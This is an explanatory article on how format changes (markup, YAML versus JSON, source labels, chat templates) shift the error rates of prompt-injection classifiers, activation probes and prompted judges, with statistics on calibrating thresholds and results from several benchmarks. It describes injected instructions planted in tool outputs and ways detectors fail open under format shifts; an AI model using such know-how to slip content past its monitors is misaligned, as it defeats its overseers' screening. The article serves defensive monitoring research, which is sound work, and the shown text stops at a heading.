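# Do a detector's error rates survive changes in input format?

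## What is an operating threshold, and what does a certified error rate promise?

Operators of language models often use detectors, which are programs that screen the text entering or leaving a model. A detector raises an alarm when the text looks harmful, such as a request for help with building a weapon or an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page for the model to obey. Most detectors compute a score that rises with how suspicious the input looks, then compare it with a fixed cut-off. The operator chooses the cut-off before release, typically so that the detector flags a small stated share of harmless inputs, such as 1%.

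The operator measures the share of flagged inputs on a particular collection of inputs in a particular format. In service, the format may change, so that the same content arrives as a web page, a JSON record or a message inside another model's template. Traffic may also drift, as users start to send different things. Either can change the share of flagged inputs even if the cut-off stays the same. An operator's protection against this depends on how the operator chose the cut-off and on exactly what the stated error rate guarantees.

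### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The operating threshold is the score at or above which a detector flags an input. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful inputs it flags. The two rates at a given threshold make up the detector's operating point.

| Messages | Scores, lowest to highest |
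|---|---|
| Harmless (10) | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.58, 0.81 |
| Harmful (5) | 0.35, 0.62, 0.77, 0.90, 0.97 |

At an operating threshold of 0.60, the detector flags one of the ten harmless messages and four of the five harmful ones, so its FPR is 10% and its detection rate is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false alarm but halves the detection rate to 40%. Lowering it to 0.30 catches all five harmful messages but raises the FPR to 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection rate against FPR over every possible threshold.

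Researchers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in 45 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly at the threshold an operator needs. In this table, the harmless message that scored 0.81 outscores three of the five harmful messages. An operator who could tolerate no false alarms would have to set the threshold above 0.81 and would miss those three.

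### What a detector reads

Text classifiers, the simplest detectors to deploy, are small language models trained to estimate the probability that a piece of text is harmful. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data that a model will read. The classifiers were used to protect an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email search or a bank transfer. The classifier screens each tool's output before the agent sees it. It reads only the text, and at most 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, depending on the model.

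A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, rather than text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token, so the builder has to choose a layer and a position. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), the main probe for one agent test used layer 14 of a Qwen2.5-7B model at the last token of the request, and a secondary version used the average over the whole request. Gao proves that the activations contain no information that the full input lacks, since the model computes them from that input. Probes are attractive because the model has already computed the activations, and copying out the layer added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

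Gao's averaging probe also shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detection rate at a given threshold. The probe predicted whether an agent would go on to carry out an injected instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. The two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single runs and the detection rate over cases of ten attempts each. The 38 cases were also two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand.

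The third option is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether an input is harmful. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first token of the answer. Judges that return only a verdict have no threshold to adjust, so their operating point depends entirely on their instructions.

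### Setting the threshold from harmless inputs

To set a threshold for a given FPR, an operator needs only harmless inputs. The operator runs the detector on n of them, the calibration set, and sorts the scores. For a target rate α, the rule takes the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets stand for rounding up. The detector then flags any input that scores strictly above this value, which puts the operating threshold a hair above the k-th score. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, so k is 991 and nine calibration scores lie above the cut.

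This rule comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns arbitrary scores into decisions with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to limit false positives in outlier detection. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use it for a detector of manipulated images and give a short proof. The proof assumes that every order of the n calibration scores and the next harmless score is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from lowest to highest. It sets off an alarm only if its rank is above k, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α. In the example it is 10/1,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower it. *Design-based conformal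 prediction* (2023) points out that the result is exact for a sample of any size.

The proof does not require the detector to be any good. Random scores would also meet the target, but they would flag harmful inputs at about the same rate as harmless ones.

The rule sets a high threshold when the calibration set is small. For the ten harmless scores in the table and a target of 10%, it gives k = 10. This puts the threshold at 0.81, where the detector catches two in five harmful messages, although a threshold of 0.60 also had a measured FPR of 10%. For a target of 5%, the rule gives k = 11. There is no eleventh score, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the detector never raises an alarm. A finite threshold needs at least 19 calibration inputs for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

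The assumption that every order is equally probable is called exchangeability. It means that the order in which the harmless inputs arrived carries no information. If the calibration scores were shuffled together with the score of the next harmless input from live traffic, nobody should be able to pick out the new score more often than by chance. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. If the calibration inputs were plain text, the live ones are JSON and the detector scores JSON higher, the new score is easy to spot and the proof no longer applies. The condition concerns scores, so a format change that doesn't affect them does no harm. Yun and colleagues saw both outcomes with harmless images and a threshold set for a 5% FPR. The FPR was 5.22% after a change of brightness and 78.78% after heavy pixelation.

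Even where exchangeability holds, the promised error rate is an average over calibration sets. An operator has just one set, and the true FPR at the resulting threshold will be somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this FPR, which is a Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 10% target, the FPR typically falls between 8% and 12%. For a 5% target, Yun and colleagues drew 100 calibration sets of 100 images each and found a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, with one set in twenty giving an FPR above 8.3%. With sets of 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points. That figure understates the variation because all the sets came from the same 5,000 images and overlapped heavily. Independent sets of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

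A certified error rate also averages over kinds of input. Suppose 5% of harmless traffic is JSON, and a detector flags all of it and no other harmless message. Its FPR is exactly 5%, which meets the target, even though JSON users cannot get any harmless message through. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with two groups of people, where one group gets all the errors and the overall rate is still correct.

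### Three claims that go by the name "certified"

When a developer calls an error rate certified, the word may stand for any of three claims of very different strength.

The weakest promise is a rate measured on a test set. In the image study, with all 5,000 calibration images, the detector flagged 279 of 5,000 fresh harmless images, an FPR of 5.58% (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). This is a fair measurement because the calibration and test images did not overlap. Many published rates are less reliable. Liu sets each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs used to evaluate it, and notes that this favours the detectors, because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

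A threshold can keep the measured FPR within a limit while the true FPR exceeds it, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets from a known distribution and chose for each the lowest threshold at which the measured FPR was no more than 5%. The true FPR, which they could compute because they knew the distribution, was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the measured rates, did no better.

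A stronger claim is a high-probability bound on the true rate for one population of inputs. "With 95% confidence, this threshold flags at most 1% of harmless inputs from this source" is a statement of that type, and it is what "certified rate" will mean from here on. Tong and colleagues obtain such a bound by moving further up the sorted calibration scores. The true FPR at the k-th smallest score can exceed α only if at least k of the n scores fell among the lowest 1 − α of the population, and the binomial formula puts a ceiling on the probability of that:

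v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1%, this gives k = 996, compared with 991 under the averaging rule, so four calibration scores lie above the threshold instead of nine. The higher threshold gives the operator extra confidence, but it also makes the detector miss more attacks.

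Gao stresses that the calibration inputs must be independent draws from the population in which the detector will work, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability. A thousand messages generated from one template may be exchangeable, yet provide little more information about a population of many templates than a single message would. The bound can also fail if the calibration and test populations differ. One of Gao's thresholds had a 95% bound of 8.9% on false alarms, but it flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The distributions more likely differed, in which case the bound was correctly derived but did not apply to the test cases.

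In research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a model), "certified" usually refers to a proof that no edit from a stated set, such as all changes of pixel values up to a given size, can change the verdict on an input. This guarantee applies to a single input, whichever of those edits the attacker chooses, while a certified error rate applies to random draws from a population. Neither guarantee implies the other. Yun and colleagues, whose threshold rule limits the average FPR, call their system a detector "rather than a certified defense".

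### How many harmless inputs a certificate needs

The simplest certificate comes from a detector that raises no alarms on n independent harmless inputs. If its true FPR were α, the chance of no alarms would be (1 − α)^n. For α = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%, so after 59 inputs without an alarm an operator can claim, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is at most 5%. In general, a confidence of 1 − δ requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) inputs, rounded up. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% requires 299 inputs and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995, or about three divided by the bound.

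Tong and colleagues derive the same formula for the smallest calibration set that lets their method produce a threshold. For a 5% bound, that is 59 harmless scores, and the threshold must be the highest of them. With fewer scores, no threshold can be certified. This happened in Gao's test on browser agents, where only 23 independent harmless units were available for calibration, while a 10% bound needs 29 and a 5% bound needs 59. The detector therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms, which Gao declines to report as an FPR of zero. A full audit needs larger samples than these because it has to allow for some false alarms and compare several formats.

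### Why the rate has to be low

When attacks are rare, a detector with an FPR of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the operator could lower the FPR to 0.1% without losing detections, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve would be real.

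*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar case on GitHub. It describes a search of one month of issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After text from AI review tools and repository owners was filtered out, 123 candidates remained, and manual review found that 116 were false positives. Of those false positives, 53 were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. Keyword search is a crude detector, and 116 out of 123 is a share of alarms, whereas an FPR is a share of benign inputs. Still, the result gives an idea of what a reviewer's queue looks like when attacks are rare.

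The count also depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes and how often a user encounters one. An agent may call many tools in one task, and Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the outputs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the classifier PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which blocked 59.8% of tasks. Gao calculates that even an FPR of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. Rates this low are meaningful in deployment only if they stay within narrow margins, because a threshold whose FPR rises from 0.1% to 1% produces ten times as many false alarms.

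### Where the format can change

Between the author of a text and the detector, software may rewrite the text at several layers without altering what it says.

The innermost layer is markup inside the text, such as HTML tags, Markdown headings, bullets and bold type. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detection on web pages, presents its pages in several views that all keep the full injection. In the Markdown view, the detection rate fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks such as role manipulation, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

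Serialisation is how software writes a data record as text. The record that confirms a new password reads `{"message": "Password updated."}` in JSON and `message: Password updated.` in YAML. Of the two agent benchmarks in Liu's comparison, AgentDojo uses YAML and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, uses JSON. YAML also breaks long passages into new lines, so Liu could not find the injected text by searching for it and had to compare each output with the corresponding output from a clean run.

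An application may add wrapper sentences around the serialised text, such as a line introducing the results of an email search. The software then applies the chat template, which puts markers around each message to show where the user's turn begins and where the model's turn starts. Every chat model has its own markers. Metadata is information supplied alongside the input, such as a declared source. Sheltron, one classifier in Liu's comparison, takes special tokens for a text's role and source, so the same words can reach it under different labels.

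A detector's place in the pipeline determines which of these layers its input includes. The input to a text classifier that screens the bare message before the application assembles the prompt doesn't include the chat template, while a probe on the main model receives the whole prompt, including the wrapper and template.

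## Why can a change of format move the error rates when the content stays the same?

A detector computes its score from every character it receives, including braces, tags and template markers. Changing the format can therefore change the score even when the message stays the same. The effect on error rates depends on how far the scores move and whether the scores of harmful and harmless messages move together.

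### How format enters the score

The calculation starts with a tokeniser, which cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It works on exact characters, so edits that a reader would hardly notice can produce different tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses such edits in multiple-choice prompts, including "ANSWERS" for "Answers", "::" for ":" and "A)" for "A.". Tokens also matter in a prompted judge's output, because a model can write "yes" with or without a capital or a leading space, and these variants are usually separate tokens. Liu adds up their probabilities when scoring the judges. A score that counted only one variant could change whenever a new format made another variant more likely.

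Markup also makes a text longer, and most detectors read a limited number of tokens. Many of the classifiers in Liu's comparison truncate their input, discarding everything past the limit. Suppose a classifier reads the first 512 tokens of a message, and the message has 480, the last 40 of which are an injected instruction. If HTML tags add 100 tokens ahead of the instruction, the classifier reads none of it.

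Prompt Guard, Meta's family of injection classifiers, avoids this loss by splitting long inputs into segments of 512 tokens. Liu scored each input by its highest-scoring segment, so longer inputs have more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold and the segments are independent, the chance of a false alarm on an input of m segments is 1 − 0.99^m, or 2.0% for two segments and 3.9% for four. So markup that doubles the length of a document can nearly double the FPR, even if the detector scores markup no higher than prose.

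Truncation can also cut off the template. Prismor is a detector built on a chat model, and its documented settings truncate the whole prompt at 512 tokens, so long inputs lose the marker that opens the model's answer. Liu shortened only the screened text and left the template intact. But missing text cannot explain every failure, because *BrowseSafe++* kept the full injection in its Markdown pages and detection still fell.

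The template affects probes more directly. In most language models, the activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a system message placed ahead of the user's text changes the activations of that text. A probe that uses the last token is even more sensitive to the template, because under a chat template that token is usually a template marker. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses this dependence by adding an instruction to classify the input. The activations then separate harmful from harmless inputs better across datasets, even when the instruction offers only the meaningless labels A and B. The dependence can also confound experiments. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes fixed while replacing the underlying language model. In three of their 18 cases, the template or default system message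 changed along with the model's weights, and they did not separate the two effects.

A linear probe's score is s = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and w and b are fixed in training. If a format change adds a vector d to the activations, the score changes by w·d. Only the component of d along w affects the score, so a small d can move it more than a large one. The direction of w comes from the training data. If the harmful examples all had one format and the harmless ones another, format alone would separate the classes, and w would largely measure format.

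Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated this with a probe meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. The training data were 1,076 questions from standard benchmarks and 1,076 opening messages from chatbot conversations, matched in length. On these two collections, the probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as tests. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite chat messages in benchmark form, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe, trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats, made this error on only 7.2%.

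Turning a chat message into a multiple-choice question adds four answer options, so the rewriting changed more than layout. However, rewriting the messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so rewording alone was not responsible. The second probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, and it may partly have learned to recognise the collections.

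Liu found a similar dependence in PIGuard, a text classifier. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench tool outputs, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack it had not been trained on.

### What a shift does to the error rates

Suppose a new wrapper adds 0.03 to the score of each of the fifteen messages used earlier to define the error rates. The harmless message at 0.58 now scores 0.61 and crosses the threshold of 0.60, so the FPR doubles from 10% to 20%. The detection rate stays at 80% because no harmful message was just below the threshold.

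The AUROC stays at 0.90 when c is added to every score, because it depends only on how often a harmful score x exceeds a harmless score y, and x + c > y + c exactly when x > y. The error rates, however, depend on how scores compare with the threshold T, which has not changed. An input with old score s now raises an alarm if s + c ≥ T, or equivalently if s ≥ T − c. Adding c to every score therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by c, which moves the detector to another operating point on the same ROC curve.

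A normal distribution gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. If the harmless scores after the change are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the realised FPR is

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. It is convenient to choose units in which the harmless scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change. The threshold is then 1.645 for a 5% target, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%. If a new format raises the harmless scores by half a standard deviation, the 1% threshold lies only 1.826 above the new mean, and 1 − Φ(1.826) is 3.4%.

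| Change in harmless scores | Realised FPR, 5% target | Realised FPR, 1% target | Realised FPR, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Spread 20% wider | 8.5% | 2.6% | 0.50% |
| Both together | 17.0% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 0.24% | 0.017% |

The upward shift multiplies the FPR by more when the target is stricter: by 2.5 at a 5% target, 3.4 at 1% and 4.8 at 0.1%. This is because a normal curve falls off faster and faster towards its tail, so the same shift pushes proportionally more inputs over a threshold that is further out. At 0.1%, a 20% wider spread raises the FPR slightly more than the shift does, even though the average score hasn't moved.

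Shire and Kim's results for model updates fit this pattern. In all ten cases where the FPR at least doubled at a 1% threshold, it rose by a smaller multiple at a 5% threshold. In the most extreme case it rose about 17-fold at 1% and fivefold at 5%.

Harmful scores usually move as well. Suppose they have the same spread as the harmless scores and a mean three standard deviations higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.983. At the threshold set for a 1% FPR, the detection rate is 75%. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the detection rate rises to 88% and the FPR to 3.4%. If they all fall by half a standard deviation, the detection rate falls to 57% and the FPR to 0.24%.

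A detector fails closed when it flags far more inputs than intended, and fails open when it flags far fewer. If it fails closed, users will probably complain that it blocks their harmless messages. Failing open is easier to miss, because an operator who sees only the alarms may conclude from the drop in alarms that the detector has become more precise.

### Where the normal curve misleads

The formula is an approximation, and it is least reliable in the tail, where operators set their thresholds. In eight of the nine cases in Shire and Kim's first set of updates, the 99th percentile of the harmless scores was further from the mean than it would be on a normal curve. Shire and Kim could explain most of the change in their probes' FPR from the mean and spread of the harmless scores, but they rescaled the actual scores instead of assuming a normal curve.

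A heavier tail changes how much a shift in scores raises the FPR. For example, in an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the share of scores above T is proportional to e^(−T). A shift of half a standard deviation then multiplies the FPR by e^0.5, or about 1.65, however strict the target is.

A few extreme inputs can also determine where a strict threshold falls. Liu's Llama judge had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but the 95% interval for its detection rate at a 1% FPR ran from 27% to 75%. Liu attributes the wide interval to a few harmless outputs with high scores. The test had 585 harmless outputs, so only five can score above the threshold at a 1% FPR, and the mean and spread of all the scores are little help in predicting where that threshold will fall.

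Saturated scores cause a different problem. Many text classifiers convert an unbounded internal value into a probability, which squeezes large values together near 1. Raising the internal value by 1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but moves 0.99 only to 0.996. The normal formula may describe the internal values well and the probabilities badly. Rounding can also produce ties. PIGuard gives the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the top of its scale. If more than 1% of harmless inputs tied at that score, an operator could only flag all the tied inputs or none of them, so no threshold would give an FPR of 1%.

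*Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) compared automatic measures of whether a text is faithful to its source. The measure with the highest AUROC did not have the highest expected accuracy, and its scores clustered near both extremes. The paper suggests that this clustering may make it harder to find a threshold that works on new data, but it did not test this separately.

The formula also fails when the inputs cluster by format. Suppose an operator sets a 1% threshold on plain text, and 5% of the harmless traffic then switches to JSON, which raises its scores by three standard deviations. The detector flags 75% of the JSON messages and 1% of the rest, for a total FPR of 4.7%. Fitting one normal curve to the combined scores would put it at 3.4%.

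### A displaced threshold or a lost ranking

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of image probes, distinguishes two ways a detector can fail on inputs from a new source. The old threshold may fall at the wrong point among the new harmless scores, or harmful inputs may no longer score higher than harmless ones. Resetting the threshold can fix only the first problem.

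In the normal example, moving the threshold by the same amount as a common shift restores the original operating point of 1% FPR and 75% detection. Suppose instead that the new format adds independent random noise to each score, as large as the original spread. At the old threshold, the FPR rises to 5% and detection falls to 68%. Raising the threshold can bring the FPR back to 1%, but detection then drops to 42%. The noise lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.933, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

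In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested both kinds of damage on artificial data. Adding a constant to every score left the AUROC unchanged to machine precision, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large constant shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to the weaker signal. Because Varshney constructed the data, these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often each kind of damage occurs.

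Varshney's paper on quantisation, the compression of a model's weights to fewer bits, recommends plotting the scores after compression against the scores before. An operator could do the same with two formats of the same inputs. If the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, all the scores have shifted by the same amount and a new threshold will work. Scatter around the line means that the format has changed individual scores by different amounts, which can make the detector's ranking of the inputs less accurate.

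Refitting a detector's threshold does not improve how well it ranks cases. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe classified almost every case as ready at its old threshold, although only 13% to 29% of cases in the affected tests were. A threshold refitted on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap in accuracy between the old threshold and the best possible one. But even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", because the probe ranked cases only moderately well (AUROC 0.65 to 0.76).

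Liu's results for PIGuard are similar. Removing the YAML field names from AgentDojo outputs cut its false alarms at the default threshold by two-thirds, while detection rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%. But at a threshold reset to a 1% FPR, detection rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%. Removing the names moved many harmless outputs below the default threshold, but the highest-scoring 1% of harmless outputs still scored above most of the attacks.

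### A simulated loss of ranking

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a much more severe loss of ranking in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They converted 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings, which are vectors of activations from a small Qwen language model, scaled to length 1. A logistic regression trained on these embeddings detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then kept the classifier fixed and perturbed the test embeddings with random noise, a shift in one fixed direction, or a rotation, to imitate what might happen when a developer updates the language model.

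At a noise setting of σ = 0.028, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, so the classifier ranked comments no better than chance. Its average confidence, the probability it assigned to its own prediction, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Logistic regression derives confidence from the distance between a score and the decision boundary, so noise that moves a score far onto the wrong side can produce a confident error. An operator who monitored only average confidence could miss the failure.

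Sahoo and colleagues simulated much larger noise than they describe. They describe a perturbation of σ = 0.02 as 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. But in their equation, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions. Its total length is therefore about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length, enough to turn the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. A classifier that fails under that much noise is less fragile than they suggest.

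The result for the push in a fixed direction is also puzzling. Adding the same vector to every embedding moves all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, apart from a small effect from rescaling the embeddings to length 1, so the AUROC should stay almost unchanged. Yet the paper reports that it fell to about chance for all three kinds of perturbation, and does not explain the discrepancy.

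The paper cautions that real model updates may change embeddings in other ways, and lists the size of real drift among its open questions. The simulation resembles a change of format even less, because every comment kept its original text. A JSON wrapper puts nearly the same characters around each message, so much of its effect could be a shift shared by all the scores, which would leave their ranking intact. Independent noise has no shared shift by construction. Measuring how much of a format's effect is shared and how much varies between messages requires running the same messages through a detector in more than one format.

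## How far do error rates move when only the format of the screened text changes?

In a paired experiment, each text goes through the detector in two formats. The texts are the same, so any difference in error rates must come from the format or from randomness in the detector. Liu tested prompt-injection detectors this way, varying the markup, field names and declared source of harmless text. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested safety judges this way, placing fixed sentences before or after a model's replies.

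### Harmless text with certain labels

An FPR is only meaningful if the inputs counted as harmless really are harmless. To ensure this, Liu replayed the sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo provides as the solution to each task. The calls ran in the benchmark's simulated environment with no language model involved and no attack planted, so the outputs contain no injections. Liu recorded each output exactly as an agent would receive it. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and another 1,533 from the 675 tasks of τ-bench.

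To get harmful outputs, Liu planted an attack at every point where AgentDojo lets an outsider write text, then ran the same calls again. Liu labelled outputs that differed from the clean version as injected and the rest as harmless. Searching the outputs for the attack text would have missed some attacks because of YAML's line breaks, so correct alarms on those outputs would have counted as false alarms. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write, using 62 attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent.

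The AgentDojo test set has 585 harmless outputs, but these are the same 195 texts counted three times. Each of the three attack templates changed 144 of the 339 outputs, giving 432 injected outputs in total, and left the other 195 as they were.

### Markup, field names and source labels

The table shows how the FPR changed at the detectors' default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Harmless text | Change of format | FPR before | FPR after |
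|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | README files | Markup removed | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | README files | Markup removed | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo outputs | YAML field names removed | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Sheltron | AgentDojo outputs | Source declared as a tool result | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Sheltron | τ-bench outputs | Source declared as a tool result | 85.6% | 4.4% |

Sheltron's results are the clearest evidence, because the screened text stayed the same and only the token that labels its source changed. Sheltron flagged about 1,310 of the 1,533 τ-bench outputs when they carried the generic label "other", and about 70 when they were labeled as tool results. A developer who connected Sheltron to an agent and left the label as "other" would have a nearly unusable detector, and couldn't find the cause by inspecting the flagged text.

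The other changes in the table removed something from the text. The README files that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. Removing markup or field names can lose some content, such as a link's address or what a value means. But neither the markup nor the field names contained instructions for the agent, so they weren't a good reason for a detector to raise an alarm.

Removing field names hardly changed PIGuard's detection rate, but it reduced the number of harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged from 39 to 13, out of 195 distinct texts. At least 26 verdicts therefore changed, and possibly more, because Liu reports only totals and some outputs may have gone from unflagged to flagged.

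Changing the format did much less for detection at a strict threshold. With field names removed and thresholds reset to a 1% FPR, PIGuard still missed nearly all AgentDojo attacks, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%, up from 0.5%. Sheltron caught fewer AgentDojo attacks with the correct source label than with the generic one (20.1% versus 30.3%), but slightly more τ-bench attacks (95.2% versus 92.3%). The AgentDojo figures are fragile because a 1% FPR allows at most one of the 195 distinct harmless texts to score above the threshold, compared with 15 outputs on τ-bench.

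Extra context can improve how well a detector ranks inputs while making its error rates worse. Sheltron accepts a trusted segment for the user's request, although its documentation does not describe this use. Supplying the request raised the AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91. However, the FPR at the default threshold more than doubled on AgentDojo, to 26.0%, and rose from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. Detection on AgentDojo at a 1% FPR fell to 9.0%. This change added information as well as altering the format.

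### Ordinary prose and tool output

Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 passages of ordinary text, drawn about equally from README files, business emails and educational web pages. The FPRs on this text poorly predicted the FPRs on tool outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs (YAML) | τ-bench outputs (JSON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
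| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI v2, a classifier released in 2024, flagged 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails. Its false positive rate on τ-bench outputs was more than a hundred times its rate on web pages, and its false alarms would have blocked 80.3% of tasks. Qualifire Sentinel showed the opposite pattern, flagging nearly a fifth of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs.

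These comparisons are not paired, so format may account for only part of each gap. A flight booking differs from a web page in subject and vocabulary as well as layout, and the benchmarks behind the YAML and JSON columns simulate different businesses.

The ranking of the fifteen detectors by FPR was fairly stable between the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). This stability helps an operator choose a detector but is of little use for predicting its error rate. Prismor's FPR was seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo, while that of a smaller ProtectAI model fell from 12.1% to 1.4%.

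Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs on each benchmark, and each caught more than half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Tool output therefore doesn't have to cause false alarms. Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both benchmarks, 82.2% and 100.0%. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in the five training sources most likely to contain it. Training on agent data may help but may not be necessary, since Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't mention any.

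Detection rates varied much more between benchmarks than the FPR ranking did. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Prismor caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Liu's two prompted judges varied less on the agent benchmarks, with detection rates between 54% and 78%, but caught less than 15% of the BIPIA attacks. The benchmarks differ in their attacks as well as their formats. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, which suits a detector like Prismor that learned from direct prompts, so Prismor's poor result on τ-bench may have little to do with JSON.

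### Fixed sentences around an unchanged reply

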